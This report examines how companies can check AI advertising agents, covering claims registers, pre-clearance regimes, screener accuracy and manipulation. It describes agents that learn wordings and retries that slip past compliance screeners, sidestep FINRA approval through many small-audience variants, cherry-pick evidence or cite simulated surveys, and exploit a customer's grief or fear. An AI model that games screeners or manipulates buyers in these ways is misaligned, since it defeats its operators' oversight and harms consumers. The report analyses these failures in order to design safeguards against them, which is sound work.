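A claims register lets software apply the rule. It lists each approved claim with its evidence, limits and expiry date. The only objective claims the agent may make are those in the register.

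*Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Claim Advisor, a working tool at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble that searches two collections. The first, the "claim log", contains legally approved claims, each linked to its technical documents. The second contains the results of studies in which consumers picked the most and least appealing claims from a set. Staff can reuse a claim from the log, but a claim from the consumer studies still needs technical tests and legal review.

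Appeal is much easier to optimize than evidence. Human experts wrote 30 claims for the first of three rounds, and consumers found 20 percent of them highly appealing. A language model used the results to write 30 new claims for the second round and 30 more for the third. All 30 claims in the third round were highly appealing. The studies measured preference, so we can't tell from them how many of those 30 claims the company could support.

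In the traditional process that Liang and colleagues describe, a company looks for scientific support after consumers have chosen their favorite claims. This order is safe as long as the tests are private. An agent that tests variations on a live audience publishes each one, so the check for scientific support has to come before anyone sees it.

An entry for the boots might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
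|---|---|
| Approved claim | "Keeps feet dry in light rain" |
| Evidence | Laboratory water test on the finished boot, with the date, the number of pairs and the method |
| Products covered | The leather model only |
| Contrary evidence | The boots leak in standing water |
| Wording that needs separate approval | "Waterproof", "any weather", "proven" |
| Pictures ruled out | Streams, puddles, deep snow |
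| Expires | After 12 months, or as soon as the supplier changes the material or stitching |

The entry should include the number of pairs and the method because a weak test can look impressive without those details. NAD recommended that the maker of a smart baby monitor drop its safety assurances partly because the tests behind them used small samples and had no documented method.

The list of products covered prevents another common mistake, which is using evidence about one product to support a claim about another. Liang and colleagues accept reusing a logged claim for a similar variant of a product. That may be reasonable when a person chooses the variant, but a test of the leather boot is not evidence about a canvas one. The FTC's health guidance raises a similar doubt about a sports drink whose maker had tested one ingredient but not the drink itself.

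For each new variation, software first extracts the claims. It should read everything the viewer will see, including the picture, the button and the page the link opens. It then looks for an entry that matches each claim.

| Headline | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| "Dry feet in light rain" | Matches the entry | Run |
| "Dry feet in any weather" | Conflicts with the leak in standing water | Block |
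| "Dry feet in fresh snow" | No entry, because nobody has tested it | Block, or ask for a test |
| "Walk further this winter" | Could be encouragement or a comparison with other boots | Refer to a person once and record the ruling |

Matching is harder than searching. Claim Advisor converts each text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding, and compares two lists a and b by their cosine similarity:

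similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is close to 1 for texts with similar meanings, which helps in finding the right entry. But "dry in light rain" and "dry in heavy rain" are similar sentences, and the boot maker's test supports only one of them. A further step has to check whether the ad's claim must be true if the registered claim is true. Evidence that the boots stay dry in heavy rain would support a claim about light rain, but not the other way around.

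When software finds no evidence to match a claim in an ad, it should block the ad by default. Rejecting a human copywriter's headline wastes paid time, but losing 50 of an agent's 1,000 drafts matters little. The company needs to refer an unmatched claim to a person only if the claim seems worth the cost of getting evidence.

Entries in the register need dates because evidence can go out of date. Apple advertised in September 2024 that its Apple Intelligence features were "available now", when several had not yet been released. A note at the bottom of the page said that some features would arrive in later software updates, but NAD held that the main claim had to be true when Apple made it. A register would therefore have needed a start date for that claim. Mon reports that plaintiffs in a class action over the same issue asked a judge in May 2026 to approve a $250 million settlement.

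Entries have expiry dates because later research can undermine the evidence for a claim. POM's plaque figure rested on a published study in 2004, but the larger trials were complete by 2006, and POM was still running the figure in 2009. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026), a law firm's checklist, includes the question of whether companies have a process for monitoring new research that may affect their evidence. When an entry expires, the company also has to remove the claim from the old winning ads that its agent copies, or the agent may write it again the next day.

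### How accurate is automatic extraction?

No marketing department could list the claims in thousands of ads a day by hand, so the procedure depends on language models. They are fast enough, but it is harder to know how many claims they miss.

El and Zou's judge caught eight of ten misleading sales pitches, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 percent. The judge also assessed whole pitches, which is easier than finding every claim in them. Liang and colleagues report that their tool finds similar claims within seconds, but they give no accuracy figure for search.

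A model that finds most individual claims can still miss a claim in many ads. If it finds 95 percent of claims and an ad makes four, the chance that it finds all four is 0.95^4, or about 81 percent. Nearly one such ad in five would run with at least one claim that nobody had compared with the register.

Selection then favors whatever the model misses. In the earlier example, selecting for clicks raised the share of ads with unsupported claims from 5 percent of 1,000 drafts to 35 percent of the winners. If a checker removed 80 percent of the 50 unsupported drafts before the test, the ten left would be 1 percent of the remaining drafts but about 9 percent of the winners. If the next 1,000 drafts copied those winners and went through the same checker, about 16 percent of the next winners would make an unsupported claim.

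The checker is worth having, since without it nearly all the winners in the second round would make such a claim, but it only slows the drift. A company can also have a person or a second model check the winners, which are few, before the agent learns from them. It should measure the checker's accuracy on its own ads by having people list every claim in a random sample and counting how many the checker found. The sample should include recent winners, because they are most likely to contain the kinds of claim the checker overlooks.

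### What a register misses

An ad's pictures can imply claims that its text doesn't state. The FTC's guidance describes an ad for a children's drink in which the straw curls around a child like a barrier while another child sneezes. The picture probably implies that the drink prevents colds, and a program that reads only text would miss that claim. Image generators make such claims more likely. An agent could pair the approved sentence about light rain with a picture of a walker standing in a stream, where the boots would leak.

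Labeling the picture as AI-generated would not fix that. Loeb & Loeb's *AI-Generated Advertising* explains that such a label reveals how the advertiser made an image, but the image may still mislead viewers about how the product performs. The law firm cites older cases about staged images. In one, a shaving cream commercial appeared to show the product softening sandpaper, but the surface was a prop. In several others, NAD objected to mascara ads in which models wore lash inserts. A short disclaimer may not be enough for a video either. Google's 2023 demonstration of its Gemini model seemed to show live conversation about moving images, but Google had used still images and typed prompts. NAD suggested that the on-screen notice "sequences shortened throughout" did not correct the impression, and Google unlisted the video.

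A model that can read images could describe each picture and list what a buyer might conclude from it. Software could then compare that list with the register. For ads with a large audience, the company can also ask a sample of consumers what they understand from the ad. The FTC accepts such surveys as evidence of what an ad means.

Approved claims can mislead in combination. "An independent laboratory tested these boots in rain" may be true, and "Wear them all winter" is harmless encouragement. Together they suggest that the laboratory tested the boots for winter use, which it did not. The FTC gives a similar example, in which an infant formula ad includes a genuine chart showing that babies cry less as they get older. The chart has nothing to do with the formula, but readers would probably credit the formula with the improvement.

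A company cannot review every combination of sentences. A register of 40 sentences allows 9,880 different sets of three, not counting pictures. Limiting each ad to one objective claim reduces the number to 40. The ads would carry less information, but a person could review all of them.

In conversation, the customer may supply the words of the claim. If someone asks, "Can I wade through a stream in these?" and the agent replies "Absolutely", the agent has made a false claim, but the software can't extract it from the reply alone. The software has to combine the question and answer into a full statement before it searches the register. It also has to finish checking before the reply appears, because that is when the claim is published.

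Another problem can arise when an agent with access to the company's research chooses the evidence itself. An agent searching POM's files for support would have found the 30 percent figure, and a reward based on sales would have given it no reason to mention the two larger trials. From another study, on erectile dysfunction, POM advertised the result of a simple one-question measure that came close to statistical significance, although the scientifically validated questionnaire showed no sign of an effect.

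Agents can search data much faster than people, so chance findings become more common. If a product has no effect and an agent makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. The FTC warns in its guidance that comparisons made after the fact generally do not provide reliable evidence, because researchers who look at enough subgroups will find something.

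Agents can also invent the people behind a survey. Claim Advisor uses simulated consumers to predict which claims will appeal, which is reasonable for choosing what to test next. But an agent could also ask 1,000 simulated walkers whether their feet stayed dry and use the answers as evidence for a claim. The FTC advises the public that the claim "Two out of three doctors recommend" a product needs a reliable survey of doctors, so a survey of simulated doctors would not qualify. The simplest precaution is to let the agent that writes ads read the register but not add to it or change it.

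A marketing team may also mistake a high click rate for evidence that a claim is true. People who click on an ad usually have not used the product, and the FTC does not accept even satisfied customers' reports as evidence that a health product works, since they may reflect a placebo effect.

Good test results could weaken the advertiser's legal position. To find an ad deceptive, the FTC must show that the claim matters to buyers' decisions. If an ad promising "Dry feet in any weather" outsells the same ad without the promise in an A/B test, that is fairly direct evidence that the promise matters, and the advertiser's own software would have produced and stored it.

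## Approving ads before they run

In pre-clearance, a second reader checks an ad before it runs. That reader can catch problems a claims register misses, such as a picture that implies more than the text states. Most ads run without this check. Regulators and broadcasters require it mainly for television and for products such as medicines and investments, where a misleading ad can do serious harm.

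### Who checks ads today

In the UK, Clearcast (2022) reviews television ads before they air, on behalf of all the major commercial broadcasters. In France, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, the ARPP, does the same for television and on-demand video. US brokerage firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator whose Rule 2210 requires a qualified supervisor at the firm to approve most ads aimed at the public. China requires government approval of ads for certain products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually sees a drug ad only when it first runs.

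| Regime | Reviewer | What triggers review | Time | Effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK television | Clearcast, for the broadcasters | Any ad for their channels | About 3 working days for comments on a script, 2 for a finished ad | The ad can air, but the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) can still ban it |
| French television and on-demand video | ARPP | Any ad for these services | Varies | The ad can air |
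| US prescription drugs, usual rule | FDA staff | First use of the ad | No wait | None needed |
| US drugs with accelerated approval | FDA staff | Plans to use an ad | Submission 30 days before use | None needed after the wait |
| China, medicines and some other products | Government authorities | Any ad for these products | 10 working days for medicines | The ad can run exactly as approved |
| US brokerage firms | A supervisor at the firm | An ad for more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | Up to the firm | The ad can run, and the firm stays responsible |

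Clearcast reviews the script first, and advertisers upload evidence for their claims with it (Clearcast's *In-Depth Guide to Ad Clearance*). It aims to respond to 85 percent of scripts within three working days and 95 percent of finished ads within two (Clearcast's *Service Levels (SLAs) for Clearing Ads*). A response may only be a request for changes, so Clearcast tells customers to allow at least two weeks for a script (Clearcast's *New Business* page). Ads in a series, which is in effect what an agent's variations are, tend to take longer because Clearcast clears them together.

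Under Article 46 of China's Advertising Law, the authorities must review ads for medical services, drugs, medical devices, pesticides, veterinary drugs and health foods before anyone publishes them. Rules for medicines, medical devices and health foods that took effect in March 2020 also require the advertiser to run the approved version unchanged or submit a new application. Software that rewrote an approved headline and ran it without new approval would break these rules even if the new headline were true.

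In the US, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the FDA from requiring prior approval of drug ads except in extraordinary circumstances, so companies normally send the agency a copy when an ad first runs. The main exception is for drugs given accelerated approval, often on early evidence. Their makers submit launch ads before the FDA approves the drug. Once the drug has been on sale for 120 days, they submit each new ad at least 30 days before using it.

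In September 2025 the FDA announced about 100 cease-and-desist letters and thousands of warnings to drug companies. It also said it would write a rule to end a 1997 policy that lets broadcast ads leave most of the risk information to a website or phone line. These steps strengthen enforcement and disclosure, but they do not make companies get approval before running an ad.

The British figures look like strong evidence for pre-clearance. Clearcast saw 26,041 scripts and 48,562 filmed ads in 2024, according to *2024*, its summary of that year. It approved more than 30,000 ads for television, and the ASA ruled against only 13. The next year the ASA ruled against 15, equal to 0.03 percent of the filmed ads Clearcast saw in 2024 (ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres*). Radio has a similar record, with six rulings against ads and 36,476 scripts reviewed in 2024, according to Radiocentre.

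These rates count only ads that led to a formal ASA ruling. Viewers who can't tell that a claim is false have no reason to complain, so the true share of misleading ads could be much higher. When the ASA overruled Clearcast in 2025, the most common reason was that the ad misled people, ahead of weak evidence, harm or offense. A reviewer can have the evidence on file and still misjudge how viewers will understand the ad.

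France's ARPP gave 27,295 opinions on television and on-demand ads in 2025, and 14.2 percent of them, nearly 3,900, were not favorable (ARPP, 2026). Reviewers caught these problems before the public saw the ads. But three French government inspectorates, IGEDD, IGF and IGAC (2025), criticized the system for covering only companies that volunteer and for concentrating on television. AI advertising agents work mostly online, where such checks are rare.

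### Which tier does a personalized ad belong to?

FINRA sorts written messages into three tiers by audience (*2210. Communications with the Public*). It uses "principal" to mean a supervisor who has qualified and registered for the role.

| Tier | Audience | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A principal approves each one before use |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm reviews messages according to risk and need not read each one first |
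| Institutional communication | Institutional investors only | The firm follows its own written review procedures |

Some retail communications, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend nor promote anything, get the same lighter review as correspondence. These tiers of review made sense when an employee had to write each client letter and a brochure went to thousands of people. With an agent, a firm can write thousands of individual letters as easily as one brochure.

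Suppose a brokerage's agent writes a different message to each of 20,000 customers. It tells a 34-year-old with too much cash that a growth fund suits him, and tells a retired teacher the same about the same fund. On a literal reading of the rule, each message is correspondence, because only one person receives it. But if "the communication" is the pitch that all 20,000 messages share, it is a retail communication, and a principal should have approved it. FINRA leaves the question open, saying in its FAQ that chatbot messages can fall into any tier, depending on their nature and how many people receive them.

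During live testing, a variation may start as correspondence and become a retail communication when the 26th investor sees it, which is too late for a principal to approve it before first use. Software could also show each of 20,000 variations to only 25 investors, reaching 500,000 people in 30 days without a principal approving any of the variations. A firm that planned this would risk being accused of evading the approval requirement, but an agent that personalizes every message can produce the same result without anyone planning it.

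A brokerage can avoid the problem by counting how many people see a claim across all its wordings. Before the agent tells more than 25 people that the fund suits cautious savers, for example, a principal approves that claim. The bans on false and misleading statements apply in every tier.

In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA proposes to drop the dividing line and let each firm decide which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. Its reasons include the speed and volume of AI-generated messages. Firms would assess risk using factors such as the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the message, and whether it seems "tailored to a specific audience or individual". Tailoring currently moves a message toward lighter review, and FINRA doesn't say how much weight it would carry in the new risk assessment. Comments closed on September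 11, 2026, and the present rule stands unless the Securities and Exchange Commission approves a change.

FINRA's records help in judging the proposal, because firms must file some retail communications with FINRA for its staff to check. From 2023 to 2025, the staff found faults in 24 percent of the 4,501 items that firms filed before use and 10 percent of the 172,898 they filed afterwards. The rate for early filings is higher largely because firms in their first year of membership have to file early. Of the 1,295 items those firms filed, 69 percent had faults, which is about four fifths of all the faulty early filings.

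A principal had already approved these items, as the rule requires before filing. One in ten of the later filings still failed the regulator's check, although some of the faults were only technical. That failure rate is a reason not to treat human approval as the gold standard. FINRA expects no material loss of protection for investors, but it cannot tell from these filings how ads would fare without a principal's approval, because a principal had approved them all.

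Outside opinion differs. In response to an earlier FINRA notice, the association of state securities regulators, NASAA (2025), warned about firms that use AI without fully understanding, vetting and testing it. The International Council for Derivative Trading, a little-known industry group, supports the new proposal in its *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*. It argues that prior approval suited a time when a firm produced "a countable number of discrete pieces". It also asks FINRA to confirm that, for AI-written messages, the reviewer's qualifications are the ones that count.

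### Twenty thousand ads a week

The group has a point about volume. If an agent writes 20,000 variations a week and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the checking takes:

20,000 × 5 minutes = 100,000 minutes ≈ 1,667 hours

That is full-time work for about 42 people. ARPP, which has 27 permanent staff, gave fewer than 28,000 opinions on television and on-demand ads in all of 2025, although it also answered about 32,000 requests for advice.

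The usual solution is a screener, which automatically checks every ad against the rules and passes suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 2 percent of the variations break a rule, which is a realistic figure for online ads. When the ASA had language models check almost 6,000 alcohol ads, 1 to 3 percent appeared to break the rules, according to Mondaq's *AI on Tap*. Staff reviewed only the ads the models had flagged, so the true share may be higher.

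Suppose also that the screener catches 90 percent of the bad ads (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones.

| | Bad ads | Good ads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 400 | 19,600 | 20,000 |
| Flagged for a person to review | 360 | 980 | 1,340 |
| Run without human review | 40 | 18,620 | 18,660 |

Human review falls to about 112 hours a week, or the work of three people. Nearly three quarters of the ads they read are harmless, and reviewers who keep seeing false alarms may start to approve ads without checking them carefully. Even if the reviewers make no mistakes, 40 bad ads still run each week.

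The forty bad ads that the screener misses are only 0.2 percent of the ads that run, but selecting ads for conversions favors them. If they have the same advantage in conversions as unsupported claims had in clicks in the boot example, they will make up about 2.3 percent of the 100 ads that convert best, 11 times their share of all the ads.

The next week is worse. If the agent writes 20,000 new drafts by imitating those 100 winners, about 460 of them will copy something the screener missed. It will probably miss most of the copies too, because they share the features that led it to miss the originals. If it misses them all, more bad ads will run than the agent wrote in the first week. The screener's 90 percent recall on ordinary drafts is a poor guide to how many of these copies it will catch.

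### How accurate are real screeners?

Few measurements have been published, and the most detailed is far below the assumed 90 percent. Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, tested a two-step screener at the US bank Capital One. The first step selects the 50 requirements most likely to apply to an ad from a list of 460, and this selection includes 89 percent of the relevant ones. In the second step, a small language model decides whether the ad violates each of these 50 requirements.

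The best model, with 3 billion parameters, was right 66.5 percent of the time. It caught 74 percent of the violations, and 64 percent of the cases it flagged were violations. Half of the test cases were violations, so these results imply that it wrongly flagged about 41 percent of the compliant ones. Violations are far rarer in real advertising. If 2 percent of 20,000 ads were violations, the model would miss 104 of them and send more than 8,300 ads to human reviewers, who would need nearly 700 hours to read them.

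Even that is optimistic, because it treats each ad as one decision. Each ad in the bank's test data had about ten relevant requirements. If the screener wrongly flags 41 percent of compliant checks and its errors are independent, a fully compliant ad has about a 0.5 percent chance (0.59^10) of passing all ten. To wrongly flag only 5 percent of compliant ads, the screener could err on only about one check in 200. A company buying a screener should therefore ask for error rates per ad, because rates per rule can make it look much more usable than it is.

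High recall can be just as misleading. One of the bank's smaller models caught 92 percent of the violations but was 50 percent accurate overall, because it flagged nearly everything.

These models were tiny by the standards of late 2026, and Purpura and colleagues expect larger ones to do better if the trend in their results holds. But a language model both wrote and confirmed the violations in the test, so the test contains only problems that a model could recognize. The researchers intend the tool to work under human supervision.

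Clearance bodies are adopting similar technology. In 2025 ARPP added an assistant for its reviewers, based on Google's Gemini models and calibrated to its own rules. In September 2026 Clearcast launched iClear, an AI tool that checks digital ads against the UK advertising code, and allClear, a paid service in which Clearcast staff review the ads. If the staff clear an ad, Clearcast will help the advertiser defend it before the ASA, but it doesn't promise this for ads checked by iClear. Neither ARPP nor Clearcast gave an accuracy figure in its announcement.

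### Learning the screener's blind spots

An agent's reward can make a good screener less accurate over time. Suppose the agent is rewarded for the sales a headline produces if the headline passes the screener, and gets no reward if it fails.

| Headline | Sales if it runs | Chance of passing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk further this winter" | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| "Guaranteed never to leak" | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
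| "Say goodbye to wet socks" | 8 | 100% | 8 |

The third headline makes almost the same promise as the second but without the words that trigger the screener, so training makes the agent more likely to write headlines like it. The agent only needs to try many wordings and keep the ones that earn reward. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone or having any information about the screener.

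An agent can learn from the screener's verdicts without retraining. In their work on Tencent's system for repairing rejected video ads, Chen and colleagues had a language model compare rewrites that failed the violation detector with later ones that passed, and write down what made the difference. With those notes in its instructions, an unchanged Gemini 3 Flash got 85 percent of its rewrites past the detector, up from 77 percent. For misleading exaggeration, the rate rose from 66 to 76 percent. They aimed to help advertisers follow the rules, but an agent using the same method would also learn how to avoid detection. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system is optimized against one moderation system.

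The high pass rate of Baidu's *RELATE* leaves a similar doubt. People compared 300 pairs of texts for whether they made sense and sounded natural, and preferred the new system's text in 49 percent of pairs and its predecessor's in 9 percent. They did not judge whether the texts followed the advertising rules. Neither study shows that a model learned to hide violations, but neither had people check the approved texts for violations.

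Unlimited retries weaken a screener even if the agent learns nothing. If each rewrite of a bad ad has an independent 10 percent chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one of n rewrites does so is:

1 − 0.9^n

Suppose an automated check has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a bad ad on each independent attempt. An agent that keeps revising and resubmitting the ad has a 65 percent chance of getting it approved within ten attempts and a 90 percent chance within 22. A company can limit the number of attempts and send an ad to a person after, say, two failures.

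A company using such an agent should also consider how much of the review the agent sees. iClear explains why content may be at risk and suggests how to fix it. That helps a copywriter who wants to comply, but an agent could use the same explanation to find the smallest change that gets the ad approved. Leaving the verdict out of the agent's reward only slows this process, because only approved ads run, and an agent that learns from sales learns only from ads that ran.

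A second screener from a different developer can reveal whether the agent is learning which violations the first screener misses, provided the agent never sees the second screener's verdicts. The company runs the second screener on a sample of ads that passed the first and has people check what it flags. If it finds more violations each month while the first screener's pass rate rises, the agent is probably learning what the first screener misses.

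### Approving the claims, the template or the agent

A company can also reduce the number of things that need approval. It might approve each claim once and record it in a claims register, though the agent could still combine approved claims in misleading ways. Approving a template also sets which claims appear together.

Under FINRA's rule, a firm that has filed a template need not file later versions if it changes only the statistics or certain factual passages, such as a description of what the market did. FINRA also says that a new color scheme or a layout for phones isn't a material change. These exemptions apply only to filing with FINRA, so a principal still has to approve new retail communications.

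The boot maker could build a template with four headlines, five pictures and ten descriptions. A person can check all 200 combinations in about 17 hours. If the ads otherwise differ only in the town's name and the local price, 100 towns bring the total to 20,000 ads. The agent can still test which combination sells best in each town, but it can't add a new promise.

Even a town's name can change what an ad claims. "Ready for winter in [town]" is harmless in Lisbon, but in a town with deep snow it implies that the boots can handle the snow, which nobody has tested. The reviewer therefore has to approve the range of values that can fill the blank as well as the words around it.

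The loosest option is to approve the agent based on its pre-launch test and then let it write freely. Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent requires checking 3,800 ads from a new version. At five minutes each, that takes people about 317 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to read one week's output.

A company should test and approve an agent again when it changes the agent's model, reward or instructions, or when a supplier updates a hosted model. A new model may behave differently, and a new reward can favor different claims. The company should also repeat the test before the agent advertises a new type of product, because a model that is reliable about boots may not be reliable about vitamins. If an agent learns from sales every day, it soon differs from the version the company approved. The company can solve this by keeping the live version fixed while it trains a copy, then testing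 the copy before it takes over.

FINRA's treatment of new firms is a useful model for an agent's trial period. New firms must file their public ads at least ten business days before use for a year, and FINRA can put an established firm back under such a requirement if it breaks the rules. About 60 percent of first-year filers used up part of that year by waiting at least 91 business days to file anything, so FINRA proposes to start the year at the first filing. An agent's trial should likewise run for a set number of ads, since a month with few ads gives reviewers little evidence about the agent.

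The weakness of approving an agent is that the company accepts an error rate. An agent with an approved rate of 2 percent still writes 400 bad ads a week, so the company also needs a screener and someone to sample the ads that run. The boot maker could sensibly let the agent choose freely among approved template combinations, screen any new wording and have a person read what the screener flags. A person should review every claim that the boots prevent injuries, because a mistake there could hurt someone.

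### Cost, competition and free speech

At $48 an hour, a five-minute check costs $4. An ad that gets 1,000 impressions at the earlier price costs $10 to run, so checking it would add 40 percent. The delay may cost the company more than the check. At Google's 48-hour refresh rate, an ad could go through seven versions during a two-week clearance. The expense and delay are good arguments against having a person read every variation, but weaker ones against having a person approve claims and templates, because the company pays for that approval once and the agent can then test combinations at any speed.

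Pre-clearance may also favor large companies, which have the lawyers and time to deal with it. Only about 7,000 of the UK's 3 million advertisers run television campaigns, according to Clearcast figures that Pennington (2025) cites. Broadcasters blame the price and complexity of television advertising, and clearance is only part of that, so we can't tell from this figure how many firms clearance keeps out.

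Automation can make it easier to get ads approved. The British broadcaster Sky now offers small firms a tool that makes television ads from their websites and has Clearcast's approval process built in (Cross-Kovoor, 2026, *Sky Media Launches AI Creative Toolkit for SMEs*). ITV's ad generator goes further. Its developers trained a model to write ads that comply with the UK broadcasting code, which they say "reduces the clearance process" (PPC Land, *ITV launches GenAI Ads Manager with Magnite technology*). This saves work if the model has learned the code, but the remaining checks matter more than before if it has learned only what reviewers tend to pass.

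Exempting newcomers from review to help them would be a mistake. FINRA's staff found faults in 69 percent of new firms' filings, so an exemption would remove review where staff find the most problems. Free or cheap review for small firms would lower the barrier without that risk.

The free speech objection applies to checks that a government requires. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which officials stop speech before anyone hears it. Advertising has weaker protection. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the US Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on ads that promoted the use of electricity, and set out a test for such restrictions:

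1. The ad must concern a lawful activity and not be misleading, or the Constitution does not protect it.
2. The government must have a substantial interest in the restriction.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. It must not be more extensive than necessary.

Supporters of pre-clearance can point to the first step, under which misleading ads get no protection. But to find those ads, a reviewer also has to hold back honest ones. In the example, the screener stops 980 good ads a week to catch 360 bad ones. The Court left some room for such a system in a footnote. It called commercial speech "such a sturdy brand of expression" that the usual doctrine on prior restraint may not apply, and it suggested that New York could preview the utility's advertising campaigns.

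A law that made every advertiser wait for government approval would probably fail the fourth step, because the government could use narrower measures. It could require approval only of ads for the riskiest products, or require companies to file ads when they first run them, as the FDA usually does. The objection does not apply to a company that checks its own agent's ads, or to a private broadcaster that refuses to air an ad until someone has cleared it.

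## Judging pressure and manipulation without false claims

An agent can sell without making a false statement by hurrying people, making them feel guilty, flattering them, asking again after they refuse, or waiting until they are tired or upset. It can also tell each customer a different true thing, chosen for what that customer fears. A claims register and human review mainly cover statements that evidence can support or contradict, and a file of test reports cannot show whether an agent used these tactics.

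### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh and leaves them free to refuse. Manipulation bypasses or exploits their judgment. Coercion makes it hard to refuse, by threatening people or preventing them from leaving.

Researchers do not agree on where manipulation starts. *What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 academic papers, along with laws and regulatory documents, on "dark patterns", which are screen designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Some definitions depend on the designer's intention, and others on how the design works or the harm it does. Intention is the least useful criterion for judging an advertising agent, because an agent can drift into manipulation without intending to.

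It is more practical to ask two questions: does the message contain information relevant to whether the product suits the customers, and would the seller be willing to tell them why they are getting the message now?

If a shop has only three pairs of boots left in a customer's size, a notice saying "Only three pairs left in your size" is persuasion, because it is useful to someone who wants the boots and the shop can easily explain why it appeared. But the same notice misleads people if the warehouse holds 400 more pairs and the shop lists them three at a time, even though the number on the screen is correct.

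A lonely customer asks a shop's chatbot about boots late one evening and mentions that his wife, who used to walk with him, has died. The chatbot consoles him for ten minutes, then suggests that new boots would be a way to honor her. It has made no objective claim, but this is manipulation because his grief has no bearing on whether the boots suit him, and no shop would want to explain the timing of the suggestion. Consoling him without the suggestion would have been harmless, and so would answering a question about ankle support.

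**Different true messages for different people.** Telling a hill walker about grip and a commuter about comfort is persuasion. If the agent infers from a woman's searches that she recently fell and sends her a true statistic about deaths from falls, that is manipulation, because she didn't ask for it and the agent chose it for its effect on her fear. A reviewer who read each customer's message separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

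A customer has a right to return a pair of boots, but the agent won't issue the return label until she has listened to three offers. Even if the offers are honest and generous, this is coercion, because she has to sit through them to get something the shop already owes her.

The two questions allow emotional appeals, which most advertising uses. A picture of a happy family on a hillside is acceptable, for example, since the shop could readily explain why it is there. The objection that the widower might be glad he bought the boots is harder to answer. A supervisor can't settle that by reading the conversation, so a company also needs to find out later what customers think of their purchases.

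### Pressure that tests well without AI

Ordinary testing already rewards manipulation. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered a large sample of Americans a fictitious plan to protect their data from identity theft. Participants believed that their own money was at stake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*. One group could simply accept or decline. A second saw mild dark patterns, such as a button labeled "Accept and continue (recommended)" next to one labeled "Other options". A third had to get through several more screens before they could decline.

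Strahilevitz later presented the results to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022):

| Version | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

If sign-ups on the neutral screen reflect how many people wanted the plan, more than half of the sign-ups under the mild version came from people who would otherwise have declined. Under the aggressive version, the share was about 70 percent. An optimizer would find this advantage quickly. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing the mild version's 25 percent sign-up rate from the neutral screen's 11 percent takes only about 115 visitors per version, while comparing two headlines takes thousands of impressions.

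The mild version provoked much less backlash than the aggressive one, which made people angry. An agent rewarded for sales and penalized for complaints could therefore end up using the mild version, which is also harder for a supervisor to notice. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than well-educated ones.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining worked best. Loaded language and claims that other people were signing up worked moderately well, but "must act now" messages did not increase sales. So a company that bans only countdown clocks may remove a tactic that barely works and leave the effective ones. In both experiments, the plan's price made almost no difference once the screen used dark patterns.

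Amazon's Prime subscription shows what can happen when a company judges real designs by how many sign-ups they produce. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to leave. By the agency's count, canceling took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC also alleged that managers slowed, avoided or reversed changes that would have reduced unwanted sign-ups, because clearer designs brought in fewer subscribers.

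In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of its Prime subscription. Days into the trial on the remaining claims, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime, instead of one that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Because of the settlement, no court decided whether managers had knowingly kept the confusing designs.

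The FTC could build its case partly on employees' messages to one another, including the remark that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". An agent that ran the same tests might leave only a log showing that the confusing design had the higher conversion rate.

### How much force AI adds

A capable model can persuade people better than professionals can, at least in text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. After a conversation, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The average gift was 6.6 pence higher after a conversation with a canvasser than after a chat about something else, and 21.3 pence higher after a conversation with the model.

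The researchers had told the model to share concrete facts about what donations achieve, which is closer to persuasion than to manipulation. Its advantage seems to come from making many claims. In the group's experiments on political opinions, models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

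The effect on giving had faded when the researchers contacted people again about four and a half months later. This fading limits what a single conversation can do in politics, but it protects a shopper much less, because the shopper has already paid by the time the enthusiasm wears off. On the other hand, giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than spending $120, and the study paid people to take part in the conversation.

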